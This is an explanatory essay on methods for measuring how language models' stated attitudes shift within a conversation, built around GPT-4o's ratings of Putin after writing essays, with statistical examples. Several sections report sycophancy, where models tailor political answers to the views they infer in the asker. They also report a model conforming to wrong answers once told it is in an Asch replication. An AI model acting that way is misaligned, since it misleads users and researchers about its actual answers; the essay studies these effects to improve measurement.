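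Röttger and colleagues showed in 2024 that models' political answers changed when they could write freely instead of picking an option, according to *MillStone* (2025). *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. For the seven models with public weights, the free answer and the multiple-choice answer fell on the same side of an issue in only 70.6 percent of matched cases. Free answers also have to be scored, and the researchers used three of the models they were testing to do this. The three models' scores were correlated, but they placed a response in the same category (for, neutral or against) only 70 to 78 percent of the time.

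In the same study, changing the wording of a question, for example from "illegal immigrants" to "undocumented migrants," reversed the side a model took in 16.9 percent of pairs for the models with public weights and 4.2 percent for three closed ones. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9 percent of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1 percent. So calling Putin a "leader" or a "ruler" might change one model's answer but not another's.

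Letting models decline to answer changes which ratings go into the average. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports replies such as "I cannot form personal opinions" when models answered survey questions in their own words. Models also decline when they haven't been given that option, and they may do so more often in one condition than in another. When Lehr and colleagues tried the API and ordered GPT-4o to write the control essay, it refused to rate Putin's leadership and his impact on Russia in all 20 rounds. Refusals were much less common after essays about Putin, so writing about him seems to have affected whether GPT-4o would rate him at all.

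Uneven refusals across conditions can bias the comparison. Suppose 50 control conversations would have averaged 3.9, but the model declines in the 20 where it would have given 3.4. The remaining 30 average 4.2, so a favorable essay will seem to have had a smaller effect than it did. Researchers should therefore report refusals for each condition before any ratings.

Asking for reasons had a small effect in the few models where researchers have measured it. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation*, it brought the answers of two small models closer to those of survey respondents by 0.025 and 0.036 on the researchers' measure of distance, which was less than the effect of changing the format. When the question follows an essay, it could matter more whether the model gives its reasons before or after the number. The reasons can affect the number only if they come first, because they are then in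 the model's context when it produces the number, and the model may take them from the essay.

### When the number and the words disagree

In Study 1, GPT-4o sometimes described Putin in words that corresponded to 2.5 on the scale but then rated him 3.5. Lehr and colleagues counted a disagreement between the words and the number only when the reply used the scale's exact labels. If GPT-4o described Putin as leaning toward being a somewhat bad leader and rated him 3, they kept the 3.

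The mismatches affected some conditions more than others. After favorable essays, the average leadership rating was 4.71 whether the researchers used words or numbers. After hostile essays, it was 3.11 in words and 3.23 in numbers. This small difference affected a result in Study 2, the larger follow-up. Hostile essays lowered the combined score more when GPT-4o had an apparent choice than when the researchers had ordered the essay. The effect of choice was statistically significant in words ($p = 0.015$) but narrowly missed significance in numbers ($p = 0.069$).

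Lehr and colleagues trust the words more than the numbers, because language models handle text better. This is plausible for GPT-4o, where a 3.5 in place of a 2.5 looks like an error in using the scale. But it isn't a general rule, since Claude 3.5's words and numbers matched almost perfectly when it rated the essays for the same team.

Instead of asking for a rating, researchers can also give the model an unfinished sentence, such as "As a leader, Putin has been," and compare the probabilities of "good" and "bad" as the next word. The two methods may disagree. On questions about chance, where the right answer is known, models do well in multiple choice, but their next-word probabilities are often far off when they have to use the same information to continue a text. There is no correct probability of "good" for Putin, so if the two methods disagreed about him, we wouldn't know which to believe.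 After a favorable essay, the model might also treat the unfinished sentence as the essay's next line.

### What the request suggests about the person asking

Psychologists call cues that let participants guess what a researcher hopes to find "demand characteristics". The request for an essay praising Putin contained one, since it could suggest that the researchers admired him. Language models, including GPT-4o, tend to agree with opinions they find in a prompt or can infer from it, which researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025, six months after Study 1, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o for being too sycophantic. Lehr and colleagues themselves mention that GPT-4o rates Putin higher after a user calls him an underrated leader.

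Newer models are sycophantic too. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues put short descriptions of an invented user before ordinary survey questions and compared the answers given to liberals and conservatives. On a five-point scale, the answers differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B, always in the direction of the user's politics. On a seven-point scale, these differences would be about 0.9 to 2.2 points, close to the gaps of 0.7 to 2.1 between favorable and hostile essays in Study 1. The models and topics were different, but sycophancy is evidently strong enough to produce shifts of that size.

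However, the models responded mostly to political views the user stated outright. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect, even though these also help predict how people vote. Asking for an essay is less explicit than stating an opinion, and the researchers in Study 1 gave an innocent reason for wanting the essay.

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that models may adapt their answers even to someone who has revealed nothing about themselves. The researchers kept the questions and options the same and varied only the identity of the person asking, and the scores shifted. They compare this to interviewer effects in surveys, where people answer differently depending on who seems to be asking. If they are right, a model given a neutral prompt still adapts its answers to whoever it takes the researcher to be.

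### Rosenberg's second researcher

Dissonance researchers had the same problem with people. In one experiment, students who were paid little to write an essay against their own views moved further toward the essay's position than students who were paid more. Dissonance theory predicts this because a large payment is a good excuse for writing something one doesn't believe. Milton Rosenberg later proposed another explanation in *When Dissonance Fails* (1965). Well-paid students might suspect that the researchers were testing whether money could buy their opinions, and so avoid agreeing with the essay. He called this worry about being judged "evaluation apprehension."

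Rosenberg therefore had different people collect the essays and measure the attitudes. Students at Ohio State University arrived to see one researcher, who said he was busy and sent them to someone in another department who needed help. That person paid them to write an essay in favor of banning the university's football team from the Rose Bowl, an unpopular position. The students then returned to the first researcher, who asked for their opinions on several subjects, including the ban. This time the best-paid students moved furthest toward the essay's position, the opposite of what dissonance theory predicted. Students who had written the essay still favored the ban more than students who had not.

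Linder, Cooper and Jones replied in 1967 that Rosenberg's students had little real choice, because they had agreed to help before they knew what they would be writing. They repeated his procedure with two researchers but told some students not to decide until they had heard about the task. Among these students, lower pay again produced more attitude change. Among the rest, higher pay produced more, as in Rosenberg's study. In a 1966 experiment that also separated the two researchers, Carlsmith, Collins and Helmreich found the dissonance pattern when students argued face to face and the reverse when they wrote anonymous essays. So Rosenberg was right that the setting matters, but he hadn't shown that demand explained the dissonance results.

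His remedy is hard to apply to GPT-4o, because a fresh context would remove both the essay and the person who asked for it. To separate the two, researchers would have to leave the essay in the context and change who seems to be asking the question.

### "Do not base your answers on the prior task"

Lehr and colleagues stayed in the same conversation and told GPT-4o not to base its answers on the essay. This instruction could have reduced the essay's influence, as they intended. It could also have increased that influence by mentioning the essay again just before the question. Or it could have revealed the purpose of the experiment, because people rarely warn someone against being influenced by a task unless they suspect it will influence them. A model trained on decades of psychology papers could use what it learned from them to guess the expected result.

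The researchers added this instruction only late in their pilot studies, so the earlier pilots give some idea of what happened without it. The table shows the gap between GPT-4o's ratings after favorable and hostile essays, always with apparent choice.

| Question | Without the instruction (pilots) | With the instruction (Study 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall leadership | 3.04 | 1.48 |
| Impact on Russia | 2.90 | 2.16 |
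| Economic effectiveness | 1.67 | 1.16 |
| Vision | 1.08 | 0.71 |

All four gaps were a quarter to a half smaller with the instruction, which fits the researchers' hope that the instruction would make GPT-4o rely less on the essay. But the studies also differed in other ways. The pilots on economics and on impact on Russia had only 15 conversations per kind of essay, and in both the researchers first asked GPT-4o to agree that it had chosen freely. The wording of the first request also changed between the early pilots and Study 1, and OpenAI may have changed the model.

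Two later pilots, run to test the instruction, are a better comparison, though they had only 20 conversations per condition. Adding the instruction reduced the difference in ratings between the two kinds of essay from a Cohen's d of 6.64 to 4.04 with apparent choice, and from 5.21 to 2.30 when the researchers ordered the essay. The ratings also varied more within each condition, which by itself lowers d. The model showed no sign of overcorrection, which would have meant rating Putin lower after praising him than after writing about statistics.

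Choice, on the other hand, seemed to matter more with the instruction. Without it, the gap between favorable and hostile essays was 0.26 standard deviations wider under apparent choice ($p = 0.067$); with it, the gap was 0.87 standard deviations wider ($p = 0.001$). Lehr and colleagues conclude that the instruction removed GPT-4o's attempts to please them, which they thought were strongest when they ordered an essay, and so isolated its "true" attitude change. The instruction may have removed some of those attempts, but a shift that remains after one sentence of instruction isn't necessarily a true attitude change. The same sentence may also have made the experiment easier to recognize.

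### Naming the experiment

A model that recognizes a famous experiment might reproduce its known result. Bose (2026) tested this in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* with PsyAgentBench, a set of classic psychology experiments adapted for language models. One was Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people hired by the researcher confidently give the same wrong answer about the length of a line. About a third of real participants go along with them.

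In Bose's version, the model read wrong answers from five scripted participants before giving its own. When the prompt described this as an ordinary group task, gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, never conformed. When the prompt said the model was taking part in a replication of Asch's experiment, it conformed 83.3 percent of the time. In some replies it gave the correct length and then went with the group anyway, so it wasn't confused about the lines. When invented strings of symbols replaced the lines, calling the task a replication raised conformity from 0 to 39.2 percent. This description had practically no effect on two Llama models.

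Bose did not test essay writing, and results varied too much across the other experiments to predict what would happen there. On gpt-oss-120B, naming the experiment also produced a framing effect, in which people choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses. It barely changed anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Nothing Bose tried made the model show a sunk-cost effect, in which people keep putting money into a failing project because of what they have already spent.

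A simpler explanation than recognition is that telling a model it is a participant in a conformity experiment may amount to asking it to conform. Bose suggests testing this with a wrong label, such as calling the conformity task an anchoring study, but has not yet done so. Lehr and colleagues never mentioned dissonance to GPT-4o, although they did mention a future study, a free choice and an "unrelated task." The unlabeled line test closely resembled Asch's original but produced no conformity, so resembling a well-known experiment was not enough to make gpt-oss-120B, at least, conform.

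### A set of questions that would separate these influences

One could repeat Study 1 with the same three kinds of essay and change one feature of the question at a time. Each version of the question would get its own branch of the conversation, as in the original study.

| Possible influence | What to vary | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale and order | 1 to 7 or -3 to +3, each in both orders | The converted gap between essays depends on the version |
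| Forced choice | "Good or bad?" or the full scale | Answers flip only where ratings cross the midpoint |
| Declining | With or without "no opinion" | The model declines more often after one kind of essay |
| Reasons | Before or after the number | The gap is wider when reasons come first |
| The instruction | None, "Now a new topic," or "Do not base your answers on the prior task" | Only the wording that mentions the task changes the gap |
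| Pleasing the asker | The requester admires Putin or dislikes him | Ratings follow the requester's view |
| Recognition | No label, "cognitive dissonance study," or a wrong label | Only the correct label widens the gap |

The test for pleasing the asker needs every combination of essay and requester. Suppose it gave these average ratings, which are invented:

| | Requester admires Putin | Requester dislikes Putin |
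|---|---|---|
| After a favorable essay | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| After a hostile essay | 3.6 | 3.0 |

The effect of the essay is the average difference between the rows, and the effect of the requester is the average difference between the columns:

$$\text{essay} = \frac{(5.0 - 3.6) + (4.4 - 3.0)}{2} = 1.4 \qquad \text{requester} = \frac{(5.0 - 4.4) + (3.6 - 3.0)}{2} = 0.6$$

In Study 1, anyone who seemed to want a favorable essay about Putin probably also seemed to like him. If GPT-4o had always made that inference, the researchers would have seen only the top left and bottom right cells, and the gap of 2.0 between them would have combined the two effects.

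Telling the model that the requester admires Putin also adds a favorable remark about Putin to the context, which could raise the rating even if the model isn't trying to please the requester. Another version could attribute the same admiration to a stranger who will never see the answers. If the rating rises just as much, the increase comes from the remark rather than from who will read the answers.

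## How much ratings move without any change of attitude

Ratings vary even when the question is worded identically. In the 50 control conversations of Study 1, GPT-4o wrote about the bell curve and then rated Putin's leadership at 3.905 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.425. If the ratings were roughly normal, two picked at random would differ by about 0.48 points on average, even though Putin had not come up in either conversation before the questions. This is a base rate of change, meaning how often or how far ratings differ between two askings when nobody has added anything relevant.

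The favorable essay raised the average leadership rating by 0.8 points. A difference of that size between one conversation with the essay and one without it would be weak evidence of an effect, because two control conversations would differ by at least as much nearly one time in five. With 50 conversations of each kind, chance moves the difference between the averages by only about 0.09, so it can't explain the result of Study 1. Chance variation is a bigger problem for studies that ask a model the same question before and after some text and count or score the individual changes.

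### Counting reversals

Suppose a model has to pick option A or option B, and it picks A 80 percent of the time. A researcher asks it twice, in two separate conversations, so that the answers are independent. The model reverses itself if it says A and then B, or B and then A:

$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$$

If a model picks A over B with probability $p$, two independent answers to the same question will differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. A model that picks A 80 percent of the time will therefore give a different answer the second time in 32 percent of cases, even though its tendency to pick A has not changed.

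| Chance of picking A | Reversals on repeat asking |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 42% |
| 80% | 32% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 95% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 2% |

Over a list of questions, the base rate is the average of $2p(1-p)$, so it depends on how many of them are close calls for the model. Moral dilemmas are meant to be difficult, so they will probably have a higher base rate than questions on which the model has a settled answer. The percentages of switched answers that Geng and colleagues report are reversals of this kind. For example, Grok 4 switched 27 percent of its answers after long political readings, but a model that picked its preferred side 84 percent of the time would produce the same figure without reading anything. Their highest figure, 73 percent for GPT-5 after persuasion, is too high for this explanation, since independent draws can't produce more than 50 percent.

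The direction of the reversals is more informative than their number. In 1,000 pairs of answers from the 80-percent model, about 160 go from A to B and 160 go from B to A, so the share of A stays at 80 percent. An effective essay in favor of B should produce more switches toward B than away from it. Splitting the results by first answer can make the model look easily persuaded to abandon B. Even with no attempt at persuasion, 80 percent of the 200 pairs that began with B switched, compared with 20 percent of the 800 that began with A.

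Subtracting the base rate from the observed rate doesn't give the size of the shift either. If an essay changes the probability of A from $p$ to $q$, the expected rate of reversals is $p(1-q) + (1-p)q$. Suppose the essay argues for A and raises its probability from 0.8 to 0.9. The rate is then $0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26$, which is below the base rate of 0.32 even though the essay had an effect. A better method is to estimate the probability of A from many answers with the essay and many without it, and compare the two.

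### A measured base rate

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, measured how often models change their answers without advice. They asked a model which of two latitudes was correct for a given city, then showed it the exchange again with a second message and asked for a final answer. The second message usually contained advice attributed to another, fictional language model. In the baseline condition, they replaced both the model's first answer and the other model's answer with "xx", so the model had no advice to follow and no earlier answer to stick to. The sampling temperature was 1.

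In this baseline, GPT-4o changed 35.2 percent of its answers. It changed only 0.7 percent when it could see its first answer. A researcher who asked twice in one conversation would therefore have thought its answers almost perfectly stable, which is why each repeat has to be asked in a separate conversation.

The base rate for Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, can be calculated from other results. With its first answer hidden, the model changed 85.0 percent of its answers after opposing advice, almost none after agreeing advice, and an average of 32.5 percent across opposing, agreeing and no advice. It therefore changed about 12 percent with no advice. GPT-4o had a base rate of about 35 percent, although the researchers had given it harder questions so that both models would be right about three-quarters of the time. Since models with similar accuracy on their questions can differ this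 much, it would be unwise to use one model's base rate for another. It would be even less wise to apply a rate measured on latitudes, which have a correct answer, to ratings of Putin.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute the changes in the baseline to random sampling and to the models' sensitivity to small differences in the prompt. Their confidence scores help separate these causes because they come from the probabilities the model gave each option, and so don't depend on which option was sampled the second time. Gemma 3 12B's average confidence in its first answer barely changed when it was asked again, while GPT-4o's was about 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than it should have been given that it had learned nothing new. So for GPT-4o, the second message probably caused many of the changes. That message contained no information about the city, but it said the model could change its answer.

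The baseline is still the right one for their experiment, because every condition had a second message of this kind. But it probably overstates how often GPT-4o would change its answer if someone just repeated the question. A study of essays could include one condition that repeats the question in the same words and another that adds everything except the essay.

Many of the changes occurred when the model was nearly undecided between answers. In Gemma 3 12B's baseline, the rate of change fell almost linearly as the model's initial confidence rose. Independent draws would produce a similar pattern, because if the model gives an answer with probability $p$, its next answer will differ with probability $1-p$.

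### Movement against the first answer

Ratings on a scale have a similar problem, and it is harder to notice. Geng and colleagues asked for some answers on a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral, and scored a change as positive if it ran against the model's first answer. If the first rating is $y_1$ and the second is $y_2$, the score is

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} y_2 - y_1 & \text{if } y_1 < 50 \\ y_1 - y_2 & \text{if } y_1 > 50 \end{cases}$$

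Counting movement against the first answer as positive makes it possible to combine questions on which the model starts from different sides, but the resulting score can be positive on average even when no attitude has changed. Suppose the model is asked the same question twice, nothing happens in between, and both ratings are independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Whether the first rating is 58 or 42, the second will be 50 on average, so the average score is +8 in both cases. High ratings tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, and the formula counts both as movement against the first answer.

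For a mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the second rating averages $m$ whatever the first one was, so we can replace $y_2$ with $m$ when we calculate the expected score:

$$\mathrm{E}[\text{score}] = \mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{sign}(50 - y_1)\,(m - y_1)\big] = 2s\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{50 - m}{s}\right)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density, the height of the bell curve, which is 0.399 at its center. The expected score is never negative, and with $m = 50$ and $s = 10$ it is $2 \times 10 \times 0.399 \approx 8$ points.

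| Mean rating | $s = 5$ | $s = 10$ | $s = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 14.1 |
| 70 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 9.7 |

(These figures ignore the ends of the scale, which matter little except where the spread is large.)

The bias is greatest when the model is undecided and its answers vary a lot, and it nearly disappears when the model is firmly on one side. Geng and colleagues reported average scores from about 9 to 36 points. If the models were undecided and their answers had a standard deviation of 10, the bias could account for nearly all of the smallest score and less than a quarter of the largest.

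There is a cheap remedy, which is to ask twice at the start. The researcher uses the first rating, $y_1$, only to decide which direction counts as positive, and measures the change from the second initial rating, $y_1'$:

$$\text{corrected score} = \mathrm{sign}(50 - y_1)\,(y_2 - y_1')$$

If nothing has changed, $y_2$ and $y_1'$ both average $m$ whatever $y_1$ was, so the corrected score averages zero. In the example, downward movement from a first rating of 58 still counts as positive, but the other two ratings both average 50. The pair $y_1$ and $y_1'$ also provides a base rate for each question without requiring extra ratings.

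When a text argues for a known side, the first answer isn't needed. Lehr and colleagues compared the average rating after favorable essays with the average after hostile ones, so this bias could not have affected their result.

### The same problem in experiments with people

Psychologists had a long argument about a closely related bias. In an experiment Jack Brehm published in 1956, people rated several items, chose between two they had rated about equally, and then rated the items again. Ratings of the chosen item rose and ratings of the rejected one fell, which psychologists call "spreading." For half a century, they mostly took this as evidence that choosing changes people's attitudes. In 2010, Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that spreading can appear even if preferences never change, because a choice also reveals what someone already preferred.

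An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a woman likes a toaster at 6 and a lamp at 5, and always will. Her ratings vary a little from day to day, and on the first day both come out at 5.5. The experimenter therefore treats them as equally attractive and asks her to choose. Since she does like the toaster more, she picks it 80 percent of the time. On the second day, her ratings are back to 6 and 5 on average. If she chose the toaster, the chosen item has risen by 0.5 and the rejected one has fallen by 0.5, a spread of +1. If she chose the lamp, the spread is -1. The average is

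$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 0.6,$$

so the experimenter finds spreading in someone whose attitudes have stayed the same.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is incorrect as stated, although it can be recovered in a particular case. They also point out that people show spreading after a "blind" choice, in which they don't know what they are choosing and so can't reveal a preference. Choosing may well change attitudes, then, but a positive spread in Brehm's original design isn't enough to show it. To find out how much of the spread comes from the choice, researchers can have another group rate everything twice before choosing. Any spread between that group's two ratings can't be an effect of the choice.

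The same bias would affect a study in which a language model could really choose which side to argue. If it tended to praise Putin in conversations where it was already inclined to rate him highly, its ratings would match its essays even if writing them had no effect. In Study 1, GPT-4o only appeared to have a choice, and the researchers decided in advance which side to steer it toward in each conversation. They discarded and reran the chats in which it refused. That could bring back a little of the bias if GPT-4o refused to praise Putin mainly when it was inclined to rate him badly, but refusals were rare.

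### What Cohen's d divides by

The enormous effects in Study 1 are values of Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread within the groups:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{SD}$$

In Study 1, the spread of ratings within each group reflects how much GPT-4o's answers varied when the researchers repeated the same request, whereas in an experiment with people it mostly reflects how much they differ from one another. Leadership ratings after favorable and hostile essays differed by 1.54 points, and the spread within each group was about 0.47, so d was about 3.3. If the ratings had come from people whose opinions of Putin had a standard deviation of 1.5, the same difference would have given a d of about 1.

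Researchers who use an API can often set the sampling temperature, which changes the spread of the ratings. The software raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives Putin a 3 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4 after a hostile essay, and that these probabilities are reversed after a favorable one.

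| Temperature | Average after hostile essay | Average after favorable essay | Gap | Spread | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.40 | 3.60 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 3.31 | 3.69 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 3.16 | 3.84 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 1.81 |

The model and the essays are the same in every row, but d more than quadruples. At a temperature of 0, the model would always answer 3 after one essay and 4 after the other. The gap would be a full point, and d would be undefined because there would be no spread to divide by.

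In this example, lowering the temperature also widens the gap, because the essays change which rating is most likely. If 3 were the most likely rating after both essays, the gap would disappear at a temperature of 0, hiding a real difference in probabilities. So even raw gaps can be compared only at the same temperature.

The ChatGPT interface has no temperature setting, but GPT-4o's answers sometimes varied so little that d became almost meaningless. In the pilot on Egypt's president, GPT-4o rated him 5 in every apparent-choice conversation with a favorable essay and 4 in every one with a control essay, so the researchers could not calculate d. In the pilot on Putin's impact on Russia, the ratings after favorable and hostile essays differed by 2.90 points, and d was 18.8. Lehr and colleagues attribute part of that value to the small spread in the ratings. In Study 1, the gap on the same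 question was 2.14 points, about a quarter smaller, but d was about 3.5, less than a fifth as large.

For these reasons, a d from one model can't be compared with a d from a sample of people. A study can avoid the problem by reporting the gap in scale points, along with the spread of the ratings and the sampling temperature.

### Choosing the control text

An in-context shift is a difference from something, and researchers have at least four options for what that should be.

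| Control | What it shares with the essay condition | What the difference can still include |
|---|---|---|
| No essay | The question | Any effect of the essay or the request for it, including its length |
| Unrelated essay | Also the length and the task of writing | Effects of bringing up Putin, whichever side the essay takes |
| Neutral essay about Putin | Also the subject | Effects of the side the essay takes, and of asking for that side |
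| Equally long essay for the other side | Also the task of arguing | The effects of both essays combined |

Lehr and colleagues used an unrelated essay, on the bell curve, as the control. This rules out the possibility that GPT-4o rates Putin differently after any long piece of writing, but every essay about Putin also brings him into the context before the question. Even a neutral one might mention the war in Ukraine or economic growth, and either could affect the rating. The hostile essay lowered the rating for impact on Russia by 0.60 points compared with the control, and we don't know how much of this drop a neutral essay about Putin would have produced.

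Suppose the control had been a neutral essay that led to a rating of 2.70, instead of the bell curve essay, which led to 3.03. The favorable essay would then have raised the rating by 1.87 points rather than 1.54, and the hostile one would have lowered it by 0.27 rather than 0.60. The gap between the two Putin essays would still be 2.14, because it doesn't depend on the control. Comparing opposite sides is therefore the safest of the four comparisons for showing that the side of the essay matters, but it can't show the model's initial rating or which essay changed it.

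A neutral essay is the most informative control for measuring how far each partisan essay moved the rating, but it is difficult to write. A plain account of Putin's career could seem critical to one reader and flattering to another. Researchers could have another model rate several drafts, as Lehr and colleagues did with the partisan essays, and use the ones rated closest to the middle. They could also use two or three neutral essays that emphasize different facts. If ratings differ by half a point between the neutral essays, a half-point shift after a partisan essay is weak evidence of a change in attitude.

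The simplest option is to leave out the essay, and this condition is still worth including because asking the question repeatedly in it gives the cleanest base rate for how much ratings move.

### Variation between days and accounts

A control is only useful if it comes from the same model as the rest of the data. It may not, because Lehr and colleagues noticed differences between accounts and days in their pilots. In one pilot, GPT-4o rated Putin lower on one of three accounts than on the other two, whichever essay it had written. The researchers did not test this rigorously but guessed that each account kept one version of the model, or one system prompt, for a few days before switching to another.

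The researchers ran each set of conversations on a single account and day. If they had collected all the hostile essays on the account with the lower ratings, the difference between accounts would have looked like an effect of the essay. When a whole set runs on one account where ratings of Putin are half a point lower, every condition drops by half a point and the differences between conditions stay the same. When an account reached its message limit, the researchers waited for it to reset instead of moving to another. In Study 2, which had six conditions, they later discovered that one conversation contained a refusal instead of an essay. They reran the whole set of six, not just that conversation, in January 2025, more than two months after the other sets.

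Balancing the conditions in this way protects the average difference between them, but if one version responds strongly to essays and another hardly at all, that average describes neither. Differences between accounts also add to the spread within each condition, which makes d somewhat smaller than it would be for a single version.

Software features can also affect the ratings. In an early pilot on Putin's leadership style, the researchers had left ChatGPT's memory feature on. In the control conversations, GPT-4o wrote an essay about the bell curve and then rated Putin. It saved a note in every control conversation where the prompt presented the essay as a choice, and in none where the prompt ordered it. It rated Putin at 2.52 in the first group and 2.94 in the second. The researchers deleted the notes after each chat, and suspect that saving a note affected the ratings.

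Comparing the two main studies gives some idea of how much GPT-4o's ratings drifted, because Study 2 repeated Study 1's apparent-choice control condition with identical wording a week or two later.

| Question | Control rating, October 14–20 | Control rating, October 22–November 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall leadership | 3.905 | 3.832 | -0.07 |
| Impact on Russia | 3.030 | 2.848 | -0.18 |
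| Economic effectiveness | 4.670 | 4.353 | -0.32 |
| Vision | 5.050 | 5.175 | +0.13 |

Chance could easily explain the difference for leadership, but it is unlikely to explain the one for economic effectiveness, which is more than three times the typical error for samples of this size. The mix of accounts had changed, and perhaps the model had too.

These differences are small compared with the gaps of 0.7 to 2.1 points between favorable and hostile essays in Study 1, but not compared with the effect of choice in Study 2, on which the claim of humanlike consistency depends. After favorable essays, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 0.33 points higher when it had an apparent choice than when the researchers had ordered the essay. After hostile essays, it rated him 0.14 points lower. If the team had collected the apparent-choice conversations in one week and the ordered ones in the next, drift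 alone could have produced differences of that size.

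## Asking the same question in a fresh context

Suppose GPT-4o rates Putin more favorably after writing an essay praising him. Repeating the question in a fresh context, a new conversation that contains none of the earlier text, can't show whether the essay changed the model's attitude, because the rating would return to where it started in either case.

### Why the rating has to go back

Let $\theta$ be the model's weights, $s$ the system prompt, $m$ any notes the software has saved from earlier chats, and $x$ the question. In a fresh context, the probability of a rating $y$ is

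$$p_\theta(y \mid s, m, x).$$

The essay doesn't appear in this expression, so it can affect the new rating only by changing a term that does. It can't change $\theta$, which is fixed, or $s$, which the company writes. If the memory feature is off, $m$ is empty both before and after the essay. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model retains nothing between calls. Each rating therefore has exactly the same probability before and after the essay.

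Suppose GPT-4o's leadership ratings average 3.9 in fresh contexts and 4.7 after a favorable essay. One researcher thinks the essay temporarily changed the model's attitude, and another thinks the model was just continuing in the same tone. Both should expect an average of 3.9 in the next fresh context, so

$$\frac{P(\text{rating returns} \mid \text{attitude changed in the first chat})}{P(\text{rating returns} \mid \text{attitude did not change})} = 1.$$

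A result that is equally likely either way gives neither researcher a reason to change their mind.

A lasting difference would mean that either the memory feature carried something over, the company changed the model or the system prompt, or the difference is noise. To tell these apart, a researcher could ask the question on two accounts on the same days, after using only one of them for the essay. A new model or prompt would normally affect both accounts. Saved notes would affect only the account used for the essay, and deleting them would remove the difference. Lehr and colleagues suspected that OpenAI was serving different versions to different accounts, so it would be wise to swap the accounts and repeat the test. More ratings would reduce the noise, although at the usual threshold of $p < 0.05$ about one comparison in twenty will look significant even when nothing has changed.

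### What the test is good for

Fresh contexts are the best way to measure a model's initial attitude, which Study 1 did not measure. Asking the question in fifty fresh conversations would have measured it without affecting the fifty that followed. Kumaran and colleagues note that researchers can't do this with people, who may remember having been asked.

A fresh context is also a good control for the effect of a long conversation. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) describes an experiment of 200 sessions in which models answered questions as a therapy client or in an autobiographical interview. In half of the sessions the model could see the whole transcript, while in the other half each question opened a new conversation. The questions and their order were the same. If answers change during a session where each question opens a new conversation, the questions must be causing the change, because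 the model hasn't seen the earlier ones.

The remaining use is to detect carry-over, which requires leaving the memory feature on.

### Retesting people who have forgotten

Psychologists can also move or delay the second measurement. Rosenberg had a second researcher take it, which reduced the pressure to please whoever had asked for the essay, but the students still remembered writing it. A fresh context removes both the setting and the memory, so using one is more like testing a student who has completely forgotten the essay.

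*Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?* (Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues, 2001) tested people in roughly this position, but with choices instead of essays. Twelve patients with severe difficulty forming new conscious memories and twelve people of similar age without amnesia ranked 15 small art prints. They later chose which of two pairs of prints they would rather hang at home. One pair was the prints they had ranked 4th and 10th, and the other was their 6th and 12th. After a few minutes of naming foreign cities, they ranked all the prints again.

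| | Amnesic patients | Control participants |
|---|---|---|
| Spread between chosen and rejected prints, in ranks | +2.33 | +1.98 |
| Spread between similarly ranked prints that nobody chose between | -0.15 | +0.08 |
| Prints from the choice correctly identified (chance: 27%) | 25% | 33% |
| Of those, correctly labeled chosen or rejected (chance: 50%) | 44% | 91% |

The patients could only guess which prints they had chosen, but their preferences changed as much as the other group's. Lieberman and colleagues concluded that an action can change people's attitudes even if they don't remember it. They acknowledged that the change might have happened at the moment of choice, when even the patients still had the prints in mind. If so, the new preference outlasted the memory of the choice, as one would expect if people store attitudes as Fazio describes.

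The study predates Chen and Risen's finding that this kind of spread can appear even if preferences never change. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* points out that the false spread also appears in people who rate everything twice before choosing, and so have no choice to remember. A spread in amnesic patients could have the same cause. The second row of the table doesn't rule this out, because it covers prints that people never chose between, so no choice revealed which ones they preferred.

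Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues (2017) added the missing control in *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory*. Their participants, including 12 patients with mild cognitive impairment that affected memory, rated holiday destinations. The patients showed a large spread, as in the earlier study, but for choices they had forgotten, it was no larger than the spread between two ratings made before choosing. Only remembered choices produced a real change, in both patients and healthy participants. The patients correctly reported only 27 percent of their choices, and guessing would have given 25 percent, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a stricter definition of remembering and got the same result. These patients had milder memory loss than Lieberman's, which leaves some room for doubt.

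It is also unclear how long such changes last in people. Sharot and colleagues reported an effect two and a half years after the choice, but Chammat and colleagues object that the delay between rating and choosing differed greatly between the two conditions compared.

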